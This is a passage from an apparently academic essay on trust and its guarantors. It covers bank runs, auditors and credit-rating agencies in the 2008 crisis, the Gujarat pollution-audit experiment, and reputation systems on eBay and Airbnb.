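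Roosevelt's address looks like a highly successful access point, in which one calm speaker represented the whole system. Silber gives more of the credit to the law, because the Federal Reserve had committed to supplying reopened banks with as much currency as they needed, which in effect insured every deposit. The speech and the guarantee came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Listeners may also have believed Roosevelt partly because he had a guarantee to describe.

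The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 suggests that composure achieves little by itself. On 8 March the bank, which served American technology firms, announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of securities. The next day its chief executive asked investors to stay calm. Customers withdrew $42 billion that day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so most of the money belonged to people with good reason to worry. Once they heard appeals not to leave, customers who had never thought about where they kept their money had to choose whether to keep it there. Their confidence had become a question of trust, in Luhmann's sense, and they chose to withdraw their money.

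But these customers mostly moved their dollars to other banks. They had stopped trusting one bank, but still had confidence in banking and in the dollar. Germany after the First World War is a better example of a collapse of confidence in money itself. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. Luhmann's distinction between keeping money and accepting it fits the order of events fairly well. Germans stopped saving in marks if they could, and bought goods or foreign currency instead, while most people still took their wages in marks and hurried to spend them. By the autumn of 1923, some farmers refused to sell food for marks.

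In November 1923 the German government introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, and people accepted it even though they had never used it and their experience of the old mark was terrible. This looks like the faith that Simmel described. But the government also strictly limited how many Rentenmarks it issued, and Germans badly needed something to trade with.

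## Auditors and rating agencies: who guards the guarantors

The strict limit on Rentenmarks could reassure Germans only if they believed that officials would keep to it. Audits, licences and insurance policies have the same weakness, because people have to trust whoever carries out the audit, awards the licence or pays the claim. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Shapiro (1987) examined how societies guarantee the conduct of strangers, and why the guarantors often need watching too.

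### Why people cannot check those who act for them

Shapiro defines trust as a relationship in which a principal hands resources, authority or responsibility to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf for some uncertain future return. The principal's state of mind doesn't matter, so a nurse whose hospital pays part of her wages into a pension fund trusts the fund's managers in this sense even if she suspects they are crooks. Under Schilke and colleagues' definition, she would be taking a risk without trusting. Shapiro's definition suits her subject because dishonest managers can steal from savers who suspect them as easily as from those who don't.

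Suppose the fund buys shares in a South African gold mine. The nurse lives thousands of miles away and could not judge a geologist's report even if she had one. The mining company keeps its books private so competitors cannot read them. She will not find out how well the managers did until she retires in thirty years. Distance, lack of expertise, secrecy and delay prevent her from checking on the managers, but they are also much of the reason she needs them. Shapiro argues that the conditions that lead people to use agents also give agents their chance to cheat.

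The nurse could try to control the managers by contract, but she would need to know which investments to forbid, and she went to them because she lacks that knowledge. The fund also has thousands of other members, some of whom want safety and others profit. Even if the members all agreed on the rules, they could not see whether the managers followed them.

The nurse could deal only with people she knows. Shapiro accepts Granovetter's point that people prefer familiar partners, but she denies that trust requires personal ties and thinks such ties are least available where people pool their money with strangers. The nurse may have known her pension adviser for years, but he passes her savings to people neither of them has met. Shapiro calls this kind of personal relationship a "personalized smokescreen". She also thinks institutional safeguards help produce trust, unless they remove nearly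 all the uncertainty, whereas Granovetter sees them as a substitute for it.

### The safeguards and their abuses

Shapiro calls the people and organisations that run these safeguards the guardians of trust. Some of them set procedural norms. Outsiders can require a company's directors to disclose what they know, avoid conflicts of interest and take reasonable care, but cannot tell them which decision to make. The Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a $688 million takeover after a two-hour meeting, apparently without researching what the company was worth. But a board that commissions a report first can approve the same bad deal without being held liable. Procedures can even prevent people from being honest. Shapiro quotes journalists who complained that news reporting conventions sometimes obliged them to print, without contradiction, an official's statement they knew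 was a lie.

Organisations also divide up work to make cheating harder. If one clerk approves invoices and another pays them, it takes two people to steal. They may still collude, so some employers move staff around to break up conspiracies, but then a clerk may have to leave the job just as she has learned to spot an odd invoice.

Entry restrictions, such as examinations and licences, are meant to keep untrustworthy people out of positions of trust. They have also kept people out because of their race, class or sex, and protected those already inside from competition. Some swindlers seek a licence or inspection because official approval attracts customers, and hope for an incompetent or corrupt examiner.

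Policing includes audits, surprise inspections and undercover work. Shapiro mentions tanks of salad oil in Bayonne, New Jersey, as something a distant investor cannot inspect. These tanks were at the centre of a fraud exposed in 1963. A subsidiary of American Express had issued receipts for the oil, and lenders had advanced money against them, but many of the tanks held mostly water. Inspectors who sampled from the top found oil because it floats on water.

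Those inspectors seem to have been fooled, but others take bribes, and some have reason to be lenient even without a bribe because they depend on fees from the companies they inspect. Shapiro points out that an accounting firm may get half its revenue from a single client. If it reports that the client's accounts are false, it will probably lose the client.

Insurance and similar arrangements pay people after other safeguards have failed. Banks contribute to a fund that protects depositors, and doctors buy malpractice insurance. Some critics think insurance makes people careless. Others reply that insurers also police their customers, by inspecting them and charging careless ones more. Shapiro reports both views but later sides with the critics, arguing that insurance against dishonest agents makes abuse more likely by weakening internal discipline. She also describes swindlers who reassured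 investors with a policy from an insurance company that the swindlers managed themselves, which had an official-looking logo but no assets.

### The guardians as trustees

Shapiro's main claim is that guardians of trust are themselves trustees. The nurse can't inspect the auditor's work any better than she can inspect the mine. The auditor has expertise she lacks, works in private and uses discretion, which also made the fund's managers hard to check. If she wants someone to supervise the auditor, she will have to trust the supervisor, so Shapiro concludes that the guardians are themselves guarded by trust.

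More control also makes agents less useful. A manager who may never use her own judgement can't easily abuse it, but her clients hired her for her judgement. Shapiro compares the choice to a statistician's choice between two kinds of error, because loose rules permit some bad conduct and tight rules prevent some good conduct. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency until the mid-1980s, complained that Congress, assuming officials would not apply environmental laws fairly, had written them to leave him too little discretion to protect the environment sensibly.

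Shapiro supports her argument mostly with examples, many of them from newspapers, which report scandals and ignore the thousands of uneventful audits. She admits that she generalizes broadly, and asks why agents so rarely take their opportunities to cheat. Her examples show that every kind of guardian can fail, but they don't show how often guardians fail or whether adding more of them usually helps.

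### Triple-A mortgages

Bond-rating firms were one of Shapiro's examples. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds pays a firm such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate them, and investors use the rating to judge how likely they are to get their money back. When Shapiro wrote, one firm charged investors instead, and its president worried that his competitors were "getting paid by the people they grade". She also noticed that companies had begun to design their deals around the ratings they needed.

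Twenty years later, this arrangement failed on a huge scale. Investment banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds that entitled investors to the borrowers' repayments. The banks chose and paid the rating agencies. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of these mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007.

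Suppose a pool of loans backs $100 million of bonds, and the holders of the top $80 million are repaid first. The pool can lose $20 million before they lose anything, so an agency might give their bonds its highest rating, triple-A. An agency that gave this rating certified that investors were extremely likely to be repaid, but not that the borrowers had told the truth about their incomes. The agencies generally did not check the loan files.

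The lower bonds could be hard to sell. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained, banks created new demand for them with collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which pooled such bonds and divided up the repayments again. Suppose a CDO holds two bonds, each with a 1 in 10 chance of paying nothing, and its senior investors get their money as long as either bond pays. The senior investors lose 1 time in 100 if the bonds fail independently, but 1 time in 10 if the same fall in house prices would ruin both. A rating therefore depended on how likely house prices were to fall across the country at once, which an investor could not learn by inspecting the houses.

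Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, said at a hearing that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006. He called the firm "a Triple-A factory" (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share*, 2010). According to the commission's 2011 final report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and cut 73 percent of them to junk, the category for bonds with a serious risk of default.

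A bond can be downgraded and still repay investors in full. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that mortgage-backed securities originally rated triple-A had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013. This is much less than the downgrades suggest, though still a lot for bonds that were supposed to be almost perfectly safe, and it excludes CDOs, many of which did far worse. But investors in 2007 did not know how the losses would turn out, only that they could no longer rely on the ratings. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the two largest agencies concluded, as HousingWire reports, that their mass downgrades triggered the collapse of the market for these securities.

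The agencies may simply have been wrong. Nicolas Weill, an executive who had led the team at Moody's that monitored mortgage securities, told the commission that in early 2007 the firm believed the securities had sufficient protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). But he was defending his employer, and according to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate subcommittee released internal documents showing that both agencies had failed to heed their own staff's warnings about the mortgage market.

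Some statistical evidence also suggests that payment by issuers influenced ratings. A study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored CDOs judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study, by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

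Issuers had paid for ratings for decades without a disaster like this, so the conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation. The conflict was probably worse for mortgage securities because a few large banks brought the agencies many deals, and any one bank could take its business to a competing agency. The securities were also new and complicated, so investors had little besides the ratings to judge them by.

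### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment begun in 2009 with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment tested what would happen if auditors no longer depended on the firms they audited. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times to measure pollution.

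The rules included many of the safeguards on Shapiro's list. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, whereas a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

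The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

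Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have attracted more attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent.

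Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Auditors' trustworthiness seems to have depended heavily on who chose and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11.

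The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, so more accurate information changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on it.

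The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered too. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

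### Whether the chain has to end

The Gujarat reform added engineering colleges as a second layer of guardians. By Shapiro's reasoning, someone should then have checked the colleges, and someone else should have checked that person's work. If every layer had to repeat all the work of the one below, this would soon become very expensive.

Whoever checks the auditors needs to check only a sample of their work. Suppose an auditor could gain 10,000 rupees from a false report, and a repeat measurement has a 1 in 5 chance of exposing him. He would lose money on average by lying if getting caught cost him more than 50,000 rupees. If each layer checks a fifth of the work below it, 233 audits need about 47 checks, those checks need about nine more, and those nine need two. Even an endless chain would cost only a quarter more than the original audits, because 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1.25.

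So the regress need not be ruinously expensive. It is still a problem because sampling deters auditors from lying only if someone punishes those who are caught, and the calculation doesn't explain why the person at the top would punish them.

Guardians could check each other, so that nobody is at the top. If two guardians each miss 1 fraud in 10, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100. CDO investors relied on the same assumption of independence. Moody's and Standard & Poor's often rated the same securities, but they competed for the same banks' business and failed together. Shapiro saw that overlapping safeguards may catch each other's failures or collapse in a chain reaction.

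Mutual checking should work better when the guardians have opposing interests. An agency paid by investors has less reason to please issuers. But investors who already own a bond may also want a high rating, since it supports the price. And an agency funded by subscriptions will struggle if its customers share the ratings with non-subscribers.

Liability could also end the chain. If a rating agency had to repay investors whenever it gave a careless rating, it would have reason to be careful even if nobody checked its work. In practice, the penalties came late and were small beside the sums at stake. In 2017, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle federal and state claims over its pre-crisis ratings, or about 2 cents for every $100 of mortgage-backed securities it rated between 2000 and 2007. Most of those securities did not fail, so repaying investors would have cost far less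 than the securities' full value. But the firm could still have earned a good deal from careless ratings in the decade before it paid.

Large liabilities create problems too. Shapiro notes that doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. And a guarantor can't pay more than it has. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs, and when CDO prices fell, it could not provide the collateral its customers demanded. The US government had to rescue it in September 2008 with a loan of up to $85 billion.

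The chain of guarantors could also end in results that anyone can see. People don't need an auditor to tell them that a lift has fallen or that a bank has refused to pay out. Insurance Journal reports that the Senate subcommittee recommended a similar approach for ratings, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission would rank agencies by accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on who pays them.

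Accuracy is hard to measure when failures are rare. Suppose an agency says that each of 100 bonds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defaulting this year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. Even if the bonds default independently, there is a 37 percent chance that none will default, and the agency will look perfect although it understated the risk tenfold. With 1,000 independent bonds, the error would almost certainly show, but bonds that all depend on house prices may do well for years before failing together.

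The success in Gujarat may not carry over to credit ratings, because pollution is much easier to check than credit risk. A college can visit a plant ten days after the auditor and measure the same chimney. Random assignment and central payment could make a rating agency more independent, but nobody could check its rating of a mortgage bond by measuring the bond's risk a week later.

Insured bank deposits come closer to ending the chain. A depositor does not need to judge the officials who inspect her bank, because if it fails she can usually withdraw her insured money within a few days. A severe crisis could exhaust the insurance fund, but the US government backs the fund and can create dollars. She still depends on the dollar keeping its value, which the insurance doesn't cover.

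## Online marketplaces: ratings, likeness and platform guarantees combined

An insured depositor doesn't need to know anything about the people who borrow her money, but a traveller who rents a stranger's spare room usually wants to know about the host, because a refund would not protect her from a dangerous one. On Airbnb, a website founded in 2008 where people let rooms and homes to travellers, she can see the host's name and photograph and read reviews by earlier guests. The company holds her payment until about a day after she is due to arrive, and it may refund her if the room is not as described.

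A single Airbnb booking can draw on all three of Zucker's sources of trust: the host's past dealings, the host's likeness to the guest and a formal guarantee. Companies like Airbnb and eBay record every deal, and researchers can change what users see. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of the three sources, which historians could not do with the Maghribi letters.

### How other people's dealings become a record

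In eBay's early years, a buyer normally paid first and then waited for the seller to ship the goods. After each sale, the two could rate each other +1, 0 or −1. A seller's score was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006, *The value of reputation on eBay*), and eBay displayed it beside everything he listed. The Maghribi traders had to spread news of a trader's conduct by letter, and only their correspondents received it, whereas eBay ratings took almost no effort to share and anyone could look them up.

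Suppose that nine in ten sellers are careful and disappoint 1 buyer in 100, while the rest are careless and disappoint 1 in 5. A buyer who knows nothing about a seller faces a 2.9 percent risk of disappointment, but she can refine that estimate using the experiences of earlier buyers she will never meet. If a seller's last 20 buyers were all satisfied, he is very unlikely to be careless, and the risk falls to about 1 percent. If one of his first ten buyers complained, the risk rises to nearly 6 percent.

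Without such a record, traders tend to stay with partners they have already tested. The American sociologist Peter Kollock showed this with a laboratory market in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (1994). In one version, traders knew the true value of the goods while they bargained. In the other, they learned it only after they had agreed, so a seller could lie. *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) reports that traders in the second version were more likely to keep returning to partners who had been honest, even though a new partner might have offered a better deal. The paper compares the two versions to real markets for rice, whose quality buyers can judge fairly easily, and rubber, whose quality they can't.

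A rating system could relieve traders of this caution, but only if they leave ratings. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay users in 1999 left feedback more than half the time, even though a buyer who reports a bad seller helps later buyers and gains nothing herself.

In *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets*, Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014) analysed 14,627 auctions of mobile phones and 339,517 of DVDs. Sellers with better ratings sold more and got higher prices. In nearly a third of sales, the buyer left a rating after the seller had rated her, so she could not have been hoping for a good rating in return. Diekmann and colleagues attribute much of this to a wish to reward good conduct and punish bad. If they are right, the system needs some public-spirited users whose ratings give selfish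 users a reason to be honest.

Other people's experience also seems to be a weaker basis for trust than one's own. Resnick and colleagues describe a laboratory game by Gary Bolton and others in which buyers chose whether to send money and sellers then chose whether to ship. Players trusted more and behaved better when they could see a stranger's past behavior than when they could not, but players who dealt with the same partner repeatedly trusted even more and behaved even better.

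### What a good record is worth

Sellers with high scores may get better prices because they take better photographs or answer questions faster. To separate these advantages from the score itself, Resnick and colleagues worked with John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards. More than 2,000 people had rated him positively and one had rated him negatively. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no record. He described, packed and posted everything with the same care.

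Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because Swanson had mistakenly given them different starting prices. He sold 63 percent of the remaining lots listed under his own name and 56 percent of those listed under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight penalty to a premium of almost 19 percent.

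In Coleman's terms, a buyer who fully trusts the established seller and expects a failed purchase to be worth nothing would offer that seller 8.1 percent more than a newcomer if she thought the newcomer had about a 1 in 13 chance of letting her down. That seems too pessimistic, because eBay sellers received negative feedback only about 1 percent of the time. However, many disappointed buyers leave no feedback, and a cautious buyer may want a discount for even a small risk.

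Some of the premium may also have come from buyers' own experience of Swanson. People who had bought from him before made up 24 percent of the bidding when he sold under his own name and 11 percent when he sold under the new ones. Trust based on past purchases is also process-based, but it comes from the buyer's own dealings with the seller rather than from ratings.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought postcards from three of the new identities and posted one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and the sellers without complaints sold 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

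Buyers on eBay had reason to care about complaints, because sellers with a past complaint were more likely to get another. In eBay's 1999 data, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and no blemish got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of their next sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders looked only at the total score, without clicking through to the comments. In support, they cite Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu's finding that a seller's percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. A bad record deters cheating only if buyers notice it, and whether they do depends a good deal on how the company lays out the page.

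### Reputation against likeness

Postcard buyers knew almost nothing about Swanson as a person, but Airbnb users learn much more about each other, so likeness has more chance to influence them. *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues, 2017) tested reputation against likeness as sources of trust in a version of the investment game. Of the 100,000 American Airbnb users invited, 8,906 signed up and 6,714 finished.

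Each participant had 100 credits to keep or to invest in any of five recipients, whom the researchers had invented and presented as other users. One recipient matched the participant in age group, gender, marital status and home state. Another differed in one of these respects, a third in two, and the last two in all four. Four of the five had similar star ratings and numbers of reviews. The fifth, one of the two who differed in all four respects, had a better reputation than the rest for some participants and a worse one for others.

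Participants favoured people like themselves, but Abrahao and colleagues describe likeness as a relatively weak influence, and a better reputation was enough to offset it. They then analysed a million real interactions on Airbnb and found that people with better reputations attracted more diverse partners.

The experiment is good evidence that people will use a reputation when they are shown one. It is weaker evidence about how they choose a home to stay in, because the prizes came to less than $1.50 for each person who finished and participants risked nothing worse than losing credits. The four characteristics also did not include race, which may matter more than marital status or home state.

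Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky tested for racial discrimination on Airbnb in a field experiment published in 2017. Posing as guests, they asked about 6,400 hosts in five American cities whether a room was free. The invented guests differed only in their names, which were common among either white or black Americans. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42 percent from guests with black-sounding names. At those rates, a guest with a black-sounding name would need to send about 2.4 requests on average to get a room, compared with 2 for a guest with a white-sounding name.

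None of these guests had any reviews. In 2020, Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang reported similar experiments with 1,801 hosts in which some guests had a review. Without one, guests with black-sounding names were 19 percentage points less likely to be accepted. When guests had one positive review, the researchers detected no difference. Even a review with no text reduced the gap, whereas a guest's own claim to be tidy and friendly did not. This fits the theory of signs that Gambetta applied to taxi drivers, since anyone can claim to be tidy but a guest needs a host's cooperation to get a review.

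These experiments suggest that hosts judge by likeness mostly when they have little other information. But a guest has to be accepted once before anyone can review her, so newcomers face discrimination just when they are trying to build a record. Reviews don't always remove it, either. *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy* (Jaeger and Efendić, 2025) cites an analysis of almost 100,000 listings in 14 countries in which non-white hosts charged 2.7 percent less than white hosts for similar homes, after the researchers allowed for review scores and more than a dozen other factors.

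The ratings may also be unfair. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* points out that scores combine the judgements of biased people. If some guests give a minority host four stars for a stay that would have earned another host five, even unprejudiced guests will later avoid him because of his score.

A host could hide his photograph, but this would deter some guests. Jaeger and Efendić showed 76 students real profiles from Couchsurfing, a site where people offer travellers a free bed, and removed the photograph from a random quarter of the profiles. On a seven-point scale, students were about 0.85 points less willing to stay with a host whose photograph was missing. In a second experiment, participants also trusted such hosts less. Yet Jaeger and Efendić note that people can tell little or nothing about someone's honesty from his face. The photograph makes guests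 more trusting without giving them much reason to be, and it also lets prejudiced guests discriminate.

### How ratings lose their meaning

Because reviews help strangers win trust, it matters whether they are true. Most are very favourable. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found in 2015 that nearly 95 percent of Airbnb properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars. Some of this skew is harmless, since bad hosts may give up or lose their listings. But there are also reasons to think that people do not report what they experienced.

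Fear of retaliation can distort ratings. When buyers and sellers could see each other's ratings immediately, a buyer who complained might get a complaint back. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, as one would expect if people reciprocated both praise and blame. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels argue in *Engineering Trust* (2012) that this reciprocity distorts reputations and makes trade less efficient, and they used laboratory markets to look for ways to reduce it. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

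Airbnb could not easily restrict hosts' reviews of guests, because hosts want to know about guests. It instead tried hiding each review until both sides had written one. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz analysed a large randomised trial of this change and found less retaliation and somewhat lower ratings. But the change did not noticeably improve the quality of matches, so retaliation was probably only a small part of the problem.

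Ratings also run high because people don't like to harm someone they have dealt with. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where employers' public ratings of workers rose for years, while their confidential ratings did not. Once nearly every worker has five stars, a four-star rating can keep a worker from getting his next job, so a considerate employer gives five for mediocre work, which pushes the average up further.

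A clean record is weaker evidence when disappointed buyers stay silent. In the earlier example, if every disappointed buyer complains, 20 sales without a complaint cut the buyer's risk from 2.9 percent to about 1 percent. If only 1 in 10 complains, the buyer sees the same page, but the risk falls only to 2.3 percent, because a careless seller now has a two in three chance of getting through 20 sales without a complaint.

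Sellers can also buy positive reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers offered refunds to customers who left five-star reviews. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were paying for reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the customers who had relied on the reviews were disappointed. The paid reviewers had bought the product, so checking that each reviewer was a customer would not have caught them.

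Paying people to write false reviews is slow and fairly expensive, whereas a language model can write hundreds for very little money. In 2025, Weiyao Meng, John Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from machine-written ones. The participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, and language models given the same task did no better. By Bacharach and Gambetta's test, well-written and plausible text is therefore no longer a sign that a customer wrote it. Proof of purchase becomes more important, because requiring it means that a seller who wants a hundred false reviews has to arrange a hundred sales.

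### The price of a new name

All of this depends on a bad record staying with the person who earned it. A Maghribi agent could not easily take a new identity, but an eBay seller could register again with a score of zero. In their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", the economist Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined what happens to trust when people can freely take new names.

Suppose a seller makes $5 on each honest sale and could make an extra $40 by taking a payment and sending nothing. If buyers treat newcomers as well as anyone else, he loses nothing by cheating, because he can start again the next day under another name. Now suppose buyers pay newcomers so little that their first eight sales bring no profit, and that these sales are too small to be worth cheating on. Starting again then costs the seller $40 in lost profit, which cancels his gain from cheating.

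Friedman and Resnick called this treatment of newcomers "paying dues". An honest newcomer loses the same $40, because buyers can't tell her from a cheat who has returned under a new name. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention can sustain much more cooperation in a large market where people sometimes make mistakes. Buyers therefore have reason to distrust newcomers, because cheats would keep changing their names if buyers trusted every new one. Buyers paid Swanson's new identities less, which fits this argument, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the discount was large enough to deter anyone.

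*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (2014) describes a laboratory test comparing a market where sellers could erase their ratings with one where they could not. Buyers trusted less and sellers behaved worse where erasing was possible, and buyers were particularly wary of new sellers. But buyers who did trust made money on average, so even a reputation system with erasable ratings seemed better than none.

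The effect of ratings also depends on whether they record good or bad conduct. Cheshire and Cook describe an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Masafumi Matsuda that compared a market listing only traders' bad ratings with one listing only their good ones. The bad ratings worked better at first, but dishonest traders soon changed their names to escape them. Good ratings produced better goods in the long run, because traders who changed their names lost them. But good ratings do not restrain a trader who plans to leave the market. Kollock warned in 1999 of sellers who worked hard to build a good name, then took payment for a series of large sales at once and disappeared.

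Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare honest newcomers from distrust. A market could charge an entry fee, which would make new names expensive but keep out people who only wanted to trade a little. Or it could give each person one free name that could never be replaced, using encryption so that nobody would learn whose it was. Airbnb and similar companies have mostly chosen a cruder version of the second option, checking users' government documents. This makes it harder for cheats to start again, but users have to trust the company with their documents.

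### What the platform adds

Unlike a crowd of reviewers, a platform can check identities, hold a payment until the goods or the guest arrive, refund a buyer, and expel a seller from the whole market at once, whereas the Maghribis had to persuade each merchant to shun a cheat. These measures became common only gradually. *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004) notes that eBay and Amazon typically did not vouch for private sellers or guarantee what they sold at that time. Swanson's buyers had less protection than buyers do now, so ratings may have mattered more to them.

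Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi and colleagues tested this in 2016 with eBay's own data. eBay gives its best sellers a badge, which lets them charge more. After eBay began promising refunds to dissatisfied buyers, the premium that buyers would pay for the badge fell. Guarantees and reputations are thus partly substitutes, as Coleman's condition implies, because a buyer who can get a refund has less reason to pay for evidence about the seller.

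Reputation can work without courts behind it. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, studied a hidden website for illegal drugs, whose customers could hardly sue over a bad delivery, and found that buyers' ratings affected how well sellers did. But even these markets depended on someone to run them and often to hold the payments, and buyers could not judge from sellers' ratings whether the operators would steal the money. In March 2015 the operators of a drug market called Evolution closed it and vanished with millions of dollars' worth of users' bitcoin.

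A lawful platform is much less likely to disappear, but it is still a guardian of trust in Shapiro's sense, with interests of its own. It takes a fee on most sales, so it loses money right away if it removes a popular but careless seller, even though keeping the seller may drive customers away later. The platform also decides which reviews to delete and which sellers to show first, and users can't easily check how it makes these decisions.

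### The host, the crowd or the company

A guest who books a room on Airbnb may be trusting the host, the platform or the people who reviewed the host. Gruber (2020), in *Personal Trust and System Trust in the Sharing Economy*, treats Airbnb as a case of system trust because the platform saves users from having to examine each other. She contrasts it with small farms whose customers know the farmer, pay for the season in advance and share the loss if the harvest fails.

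The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. Guests do examine hosts, and they still care about a host's photograph when the host has a five-star average. The different kinds of trust also affect each other. *A decade of systematic literature review on Airbnb* cites a study which found that users who trusted the platform more also trusted the other people on it more. This could mean that trusting the company leads guests to trust hosts, though people who are trusting in general would show the same pattern.

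Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust* compares what happens to trust after different kinds of enforcement are removed from a simulated online market. Earlier research had shown that people who get used to contracts or penalties and then lose them trust less than if they had never had them. Reputation systems did not have this effect, and could even strengthen trust and trustworthiness towards people in general. This may be because a rated trader still chooses to behave well, so her partners can give her some credit for it.

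But they can't give her full credit, because a selfish trader would also behave well to protect her score. Strahringer and Corten, in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange*, expected ratings to weaken personal ties for this reason. They also expected traders to switch partners more freely, because Kollock's experiment implies that people do so when strangers are less risky. In their laboratory market, each cooperative act did mean less to the partner when ratings were public. But traders cooperated more often, which made up for it, and they dealt with strangers slightly less often than without ratings. On Couchsurfing, however, an earlier study found that users named fewer close friends on the site after it introduced reputation features. The two results may not conflict, because bargaining with someone in a laboratory for an hour is very different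 from sleeping in their home.

If a host offers an Airbnb guest a discount for paying him directly by bank transfer, her response can show whom she trusts. The room, the host and his reviews are the same, but by accepting she would lose Airbnb's refund and its power to punish him. If she refuses, as a prudent guest would on a first visit, much of what looked like trust in the host was trust in Airbnb. If she accepts after her third stay, she has come to trust the host himself, and Airbnb helped by making the first stay safe enough to try. Bachmann and Inkpen described the same sequence in business, where the law matters most before partners know each other. Airbnb forbids such payments, partly to protect guests from fraud and partly because it would lose its fee.

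The claim that platforms produce trust between persons is therefore too strong for most sales on eBay. A buyer who can get her money back and never deals with the seller again has little need to trust him. In Yamagishi's terms, she mostly has assurance. The claim is more plausible for Airbnb, because the company can refund a guest but cannot undo the harm of an assault or a hidden camera. A guest who sleeps in a stranger's house has to trust him not to assault or secretly film her, based on his reviews and her first impression of him.

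## Japan and the United States: trust in people in general and assurance

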